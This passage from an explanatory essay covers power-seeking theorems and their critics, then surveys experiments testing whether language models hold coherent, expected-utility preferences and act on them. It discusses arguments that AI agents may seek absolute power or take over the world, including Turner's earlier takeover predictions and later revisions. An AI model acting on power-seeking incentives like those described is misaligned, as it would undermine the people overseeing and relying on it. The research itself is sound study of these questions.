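Rearranging the utilities never turns an easy-to-please agent into a hard-to-please one, so the two belong to different orbits. Agents in one orbit all choose the first situation and agents in the other all choose the second, so we can't predict the choice without knowing something about where the utilities came from.

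Real choices usually open some options and close others, so the relations in the first table may seldom apply. Tarsney thinks the results are most informative about an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No expected-utility maximizer can do better than having absolute power, and near-absolute power is almost as good. In a world with many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out things like a quiet life, the results may predict very little.

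One agent's power doesn't always come at another's expense, either. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any of them would get whatever toppings they asked for, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way. Tarsney leaves open when such conflict would lead an agent to take power from others, and doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

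### Turner's later view

In a 2022 thesis, Turner drew much stronger conclusions. Turner predicted that most formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world, and put the chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years at about 70 per cent.

Turner has since changed his mind about what the theorems describe. He now says the original paper makes a serious mistake by treating reward as what a trained agent tries to maximize, an assumption Levine also warns against. Turner thinks the paper with Tadepalli makes the same mistake to a lesser degree, because it also considers what policies an agent learns.

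The AI researcher Richard Ngo criticized the focus on optimal policies early on. He argued that in anything like the real world, the optimal policy is impossibly complex and needs unlimited computing power, so we can learn little about real agents from it. He also argued that training might be good at producing agents that follow rules but bad at producing planners, in which case almost any reward function could produce an agent that doesn't seek power. At the time, Turner defended optimal policies as a simplified first step. He later wrote that Ngo had been right and that his own work was much less useful because he hadn't listened.

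He still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that plan using their own utility function over the outcomes they can foresee, such as how many diamonds a plan would produce. By September 2024 he was much less pessimistic about the technical problem of aligning AI and attributed most of the remaining risk to people misusing it.

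## Testing whether language models have coherent preferences

According to step 3 of the coherence argument, capable agents will satisfy the VNM axioms. Researchers can test this prediction on language models by asking one model thousands of questions about its preferences, without it remembering earlier questions when it answers later ones. Most of these experiments test only whether the answers form a ranking, which requires completeness and transitivity but not continuity or independence.

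### From answers to utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models which of two outcomes they would prefer, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. The model had to reply with only "A" or "B". They asked each question several times, usually ten, because the answers can vary, and swapped the order of the outcomes because some models favour one letter. They then combined the answers into a probability of choosing each outcome.

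To turn these probabilities into utilities, they used a random-utility model, in which the utility of an outcome varies from one answer to the next. In their version, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, the utility of each outcome o follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o). The language model picks x over y whenever x's utility happens to be higher, so

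P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

Suppose a language model chooses tea over coffee in 75 per cent of its answers and coffee over milk in 80 per cent. Assume that the utilities of the three drinks are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 0.5, so the difference between any two has a standard deviation of 1. Since the standard normal distribution gives Φ(0.67) = 0.75 and Φ(0.84) = 0.80, tea's mean utility is 0.67 above coffee's, and coffee's is 0.84 above milk's. Tea's is then 1.51 above milk's, and the model should choose tea over milk 93 per cent of the time. Other variances would change this prediction but couldn't bring it below 75 per cent. If the model chose tea over milk only half the time, no independent, normally distributed utilities would fit all three results.

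With 500 outcomes, there are 124,750 pairs but only 1,000 fitted parameters (a mean and a variance for each outcome), so predicting choices that weren't used in the fit is a demanding test.

The spacing of these utilities comes from how much the answers vary, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern derived it from break-even gambles. The two methods needn't agree. A perfectly consistent expected-utility maximizer that preferred tea to coffee and coffee to milk would choose that way every time, so its answers would reveal the order of the drinks but not the spacing of their utilities.

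### Coherence and scale

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models on 500 outcomes. They drew random sets of three outcomes and estimated how often a model's preferences formed a cycle. Cycles became rarer as models became more capable, falling below 1 per cent in the largest. Random choices would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. The fitted utilities also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately.

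They then treated lotteries as outcomes, for example a 50 per cent chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. They estimated each lottery's utility from the model's choices and compared it with the average utility of its possible results, weighted by probability. If milk has a utility of 0, coffee 0.84 and tea 1.51, a coin toss between tea and milk should have a utility of about 0.76, just below coffee. The gap between the estimated utility and the average shrank as models grew. The same happened for lotteries whose probabilities the model had to work out for itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 should equal the weighted average over the possible candidates.

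This result bears most directly on the theorem, because a ranking of definite outcomes can't show whether a model satisfies independence. The small gap is stronger evidence for expected utility than a large gap would have been against it, since a model could satisfy all four axioms and still have a gap if the noise in its answers led to the wrong spacing between estimated utilities. But an average over many lotteries can hide a specific violation, such as Allais's pattern.

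Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time, so the utilities are not just a product of the A-or-B format, although naming a painting still only states a preference. In larger models, a simple probe could also predict an outcome's utility from the model's internal activity almost as well as the direct fit could. This shows that the information is present inside the model, but not that the model uses it to choose.

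### What a forced choice hides

GPT-4o, one of the models in the study, sometimes gave the same letter whichever way round the options were. Mazeika and colleagues offered it a car or a sum of money:

| Sum offered | Choice when the money is option A | Choice when the car is option A |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | car | car |
| $3,000 | money | car |
| $10,000 | money | money |

They interpret the middle row as indifference, with the model answering "A" by default when it has no preference. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50 per cent chance of choosing each outcome, which made the fitted utilities more accurate for many models.

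But the middle row could equally come from a preferential gap. If GPT-4o is indifferent at $3,000, it should take the money at $3,100, whereas if it has a gap, it may keep answering "A" in both orders across a range of sums. The three sums in the table are too far apart to distinguish these cases. Mazeika and colleagues treat larger models' more confident choices as a sign of greater completeness. But an agent with complete preferences can be indifferent between many options, and a prompt that accepts only "A" or "B" can't record that a model is unable to compare them.

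Benavoli and colleagues prove that forced choices can make incomplete preferences look like a single noisy utility function. In their model, a person averages two utility functions, with a varying weight w on the first. Suppose option x is better than y by 3 on the first function and worse by 2 on the second. She chooses x when 3w − 2(1−w) is positive, which means when w is above 0.4. If w is normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, she chooses x about 84 per cent of the time.

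In general, let x be ahead of y by d₁ on the first function and d₂ on the second, where a negative number means it is behind. If the weight has mean t and a small standard deviation τ, then

P(x chosen over y) ≈ Φ( (t·d₁ + (1−t)·d₂) / (τ·|d₁ − d₂|) ).

This has the same form as the formula Mazeika and colleagues fitted, so her choices look noisy even though she never picks an option that is worse on both functions.

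The proof is about people and assumes this way of resolving a forced choice, but the same arithmetic would apply to a language model that chose the same way. The proof also undermines the use of cycles to test for completeness. When a person has two utility functions, her more frequent choice in each pair is the option that is better at the median value of w, so these choices never form a cycle. A model could therefore have many gaps in its preferences and still pass the transitivity test.

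### One ranking or several

Some models produce cyclic preferences, which may come from switching between rankings. Suppose a model answers each question using one of three rankings, chosen at random: tea, coffee, milk; coffee, milk, tea; or milk, tea, coffee. Two of the three rankings put tea above coffee, two put coffee above milk, and two put milk above tea, so the model's usual choices form a cycle even though each ranking is transitive.

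Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, studied the preferences of seven open-weight models. The models compared jokes, the populations of cities, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might kill. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking did.

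To rule out sampling noise, Chawla and colleagues used a stricter condition than the absence of cycles. If a model picks tea over coffee and coffee over milk, each at least half the time, it should pick tea over milk at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices. Nearly all the models' answers broke this condition by more than chance would explain, even when the wording and the order of the options were held fixed.

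The condition applies only when the noise is the same for every outcome, but Mazeika and colleagues let its variance differ between outcomes. Suppose tea always has utility 1 and coffee always 0, while milk has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. Tea beats coffee every time and coffee beats milk half the time, but tea beats milk only 54 per cent of the time. A violation of the condition therefore doesn't rule out their model, though a genuine cycle like the one in GPT-OSS's choices does.

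The different rankings don't necessarily reflect different values either. When choosing whom to sacrifice, DeepSeek-R1 14B used the equivalent of 4.9 rankings and Gemma 4 31B used one. But OLMo 3 7B also used the equivalent of 4.9 rankings when comparing city populations, which have only one correct order. The extra rankings in that task are more likely to reflect patchy knowledge or inconsistent guessing than different values.

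Averaging can make a model look more coherent than it is. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two moral violations was worse. The violations came from seven categories, such as unfairness and disloyalty. They used six sets of scenarios, each in two presentation orders, and the models answered without reasoning first.

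| Result for each model's choices in one set and order | Number out of 60 |
|---|---|
| One ranking fits the choices at least half the time in every pair | 36 |
| One ranking fits the choices at least 90 per cent of the time in every pair | 8 |
| Some mixture of rankings fits the choices | 13 |

There are 5,040 ways to rank seven categories and about 2.1 million ways to answer the 21 comparisons between them. Random answers would fit a ranking less than once in 400 attempts, so 36 fits out of 60 is evidence of a lot of structure. But much of that structure was unstable, since swapping the order of the options changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases.

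When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all the scenarios and both orders, four of the five models had a transitive ranking. For three of those four (GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok), the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. Mazeika and colleagues also average over orders, so averaging may account for some of the transitivity they found. It's unclear how much, because Wasson and colleagues averaged over different scenarios as well.

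### Making an option better

A utility function that fits one list of outcomes need not predict choices about other outcomes. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?* using outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list. For each outcome, they prepared a "ladder" of seven versions running from worst to best, with the original in the middle. They kept 100 ladders after checking that the steps were in a sensible order. A model then compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each.

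If a model prefers one option to another, it should still do so after the preferred option is improved. A ladder therefore passes against a given alternative if the model chooses each version at least as often as the one below it. Rates of 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75 and 90 per cent pass, but the ladder would fail if the fifth rate were 48. The table gives the percentage of the 3,000 combinations of ladder and alternative that passed.

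| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |

Reasoning before answering raised the score of every model in the table except GLM-4.5. Larger models did not consistently score higher. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4 in both columns, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0 without reasoning. More capable models have appeared since, so these scores may not apply to current models.

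The failures can't be due to models misunderstanding which version was better. When GPT-5.4 compared two versions of the same outcome directly, it chose the better one 99 per cent of the time. If it then chooses the original over some alternative, and that alternative over the improved version, its preferences form a cycle that a money pump could exploit. But not every failure is a cycle, because a fall from 90 to 80 per cent in how often the model chooses an outcome leaves its usual choice unchanged.

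These results conflict less than they seem to with the low rate of cycles found in 2025. A ladder has six steps and fails if any step goes the wrong way. The models' average score was 59.5 per cent, about what we would expect if each step independently had a one-in-twelve chance of going wrong. Random sets of three outcomes also seldom include two that are nearly the same, and models are most likely to be inconsistent when comparing such outcomes.

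The score is a flawed measure of coherence because a ladder also passes if the rates are all the same, for example when the alternative is much better than all seven versions. Opus 4.6 had the highest score but the smallest share of ladders with a statistically clear trend, and its average rates were nearly flat. It had also drafted the ladders, which may have raised its score. Reasoning reduced the share with a clear trend in all three sizes of GPT-5.4, so flatter rates may explain some of their improvement.

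At the other extreme, an early version of GLM-4.5 that had not yet been trained as an assistant scored only 10.1 per cent, although its rates followed a steady trend about as closely as any model's. Ajayi and colleagues read its exact probabilities instead of counting 20 answers, so even a tiny dip made a ladder fail. The study's strongest conclusion is that a good fit to a fixed list does not guarantee consistent choices when the options change slightly. Its ranking of models is less reliable.

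### Testing the axioms one at a time

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, designed a separate test for each of the four VNM axioms and allowed "Indifferent" as an answer:

- **Completeness:** The model chooses between, say, $100 today and $105 tomorrow, in both orders. It fails if it can't decide or if its choice depends on the order.
- **Transitivity:** The model makes all three comparisons between three options, such as telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that leads to a death, and staying silent with the same result. It fails if its answers form a cycle.
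- **Continuity:** The model chooses between $20 for certain and a gamble that pays $30 or $10, as the chance of $30 rises from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 5. It should switch to the gamble once and never switch back.
- **Independence:** The model chooses between two lotteries, and then between mixtures that combine each of them with the same third lottery. Its preference should stay the same.

In every model family that Tak and colleagues tested, models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often. Reasoning also helped on most of the ladders. However, the tests that Tak and colleagues used are easier to satisfy than the axioms themselves.

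The drinker with the deadly milk allergy violates continuity but would pass a version of the continuity test that used drinks as prizes. As the chance of milk fell, the drinker would switch from coffee to a gamble between tea and milk exactly once, when that chance reached zero. So the test mainly checks that a model prefers a higher chance of the better prize.

In the sample question for independence, one option gives a 67 per cent chance of $30 and the other a 67 per cent chance of $20. Both pay $10 otherwise. The first option is clearly better, so even an agent that follows Buchak's formula and makes Allais's choices would pick it. A harder test would use Allais's lotteries, where the safer option has the lower average payoff.

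The continuity and independence questions also tell the model to maximize its monetary gain. A good score on them therefore shows that the model can pursue a goal it has been given, but not that it has coherent preferences of its own. In other experiments without that instruction, the small model Qwen3-4B still chose between gambles and sure sums almost exactly by average payoff when it reasoned first. But it almost never gambled when Tak and colleagues told it to act as if it were afraid, so its attitude to risk depended on the role it was playing.

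Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models, without specifying a goal, to choose between investments described by their expected return and standard deviation. The choices were almost perfectly transitive, and every model was averse to risk, some much more than others. However, moving an option to a different place in the list, or adding a third investment that was worse than one already on offer, could change how strongly a model favoured an option. These changes altered the model's choice only when it was close to indifferent.

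The second effect violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition about adding options to a menu. It is different from the VNM independence axiom, which is about mixing lotteries. Buchanan and Foster also trained one open model to have specified degrees of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the targets. Developers may therefore be able to create coherent preferences directly, without pressure from money pumps.

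### Stated preferences and behaviour

The coherence argument is about what agents do, so it matters whether a model acts on the preferences it states. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, using the same method as Mazeika and colleagues. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back for testing.

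They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and grant proposals, and described each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes highly, such as saving the lives of people from a nationality it favoured, and others low. A panel of three other language models judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

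| Difference between the two prompts | Share of contests won by the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome mentioned | 40.5% |

The model's own ranking of the outcomes had no detectable effect on the quality of its work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, but an appeal for effort improved the work in 25 of them. The models could therefore have written better entries for the outcomes they preferred, and the judges could have noticed the improvement. An agent that wanted those outcomes and believed the sponsor's offer should have tried harder to bring them about.

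The models may not have believed the offer, but they didn't ignore it completely, since they wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the worse entries may be a learned reaction to a particular kind of request. It may also be that only large differences between outcomes affect a model's work, and the gap between a high-ranked and a low-ranked outcome may have been too small.

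Writing quality is also only one kind of behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted which donations they recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. A preference may therefore guide a model's choices without making it work harder for the option it prefers.
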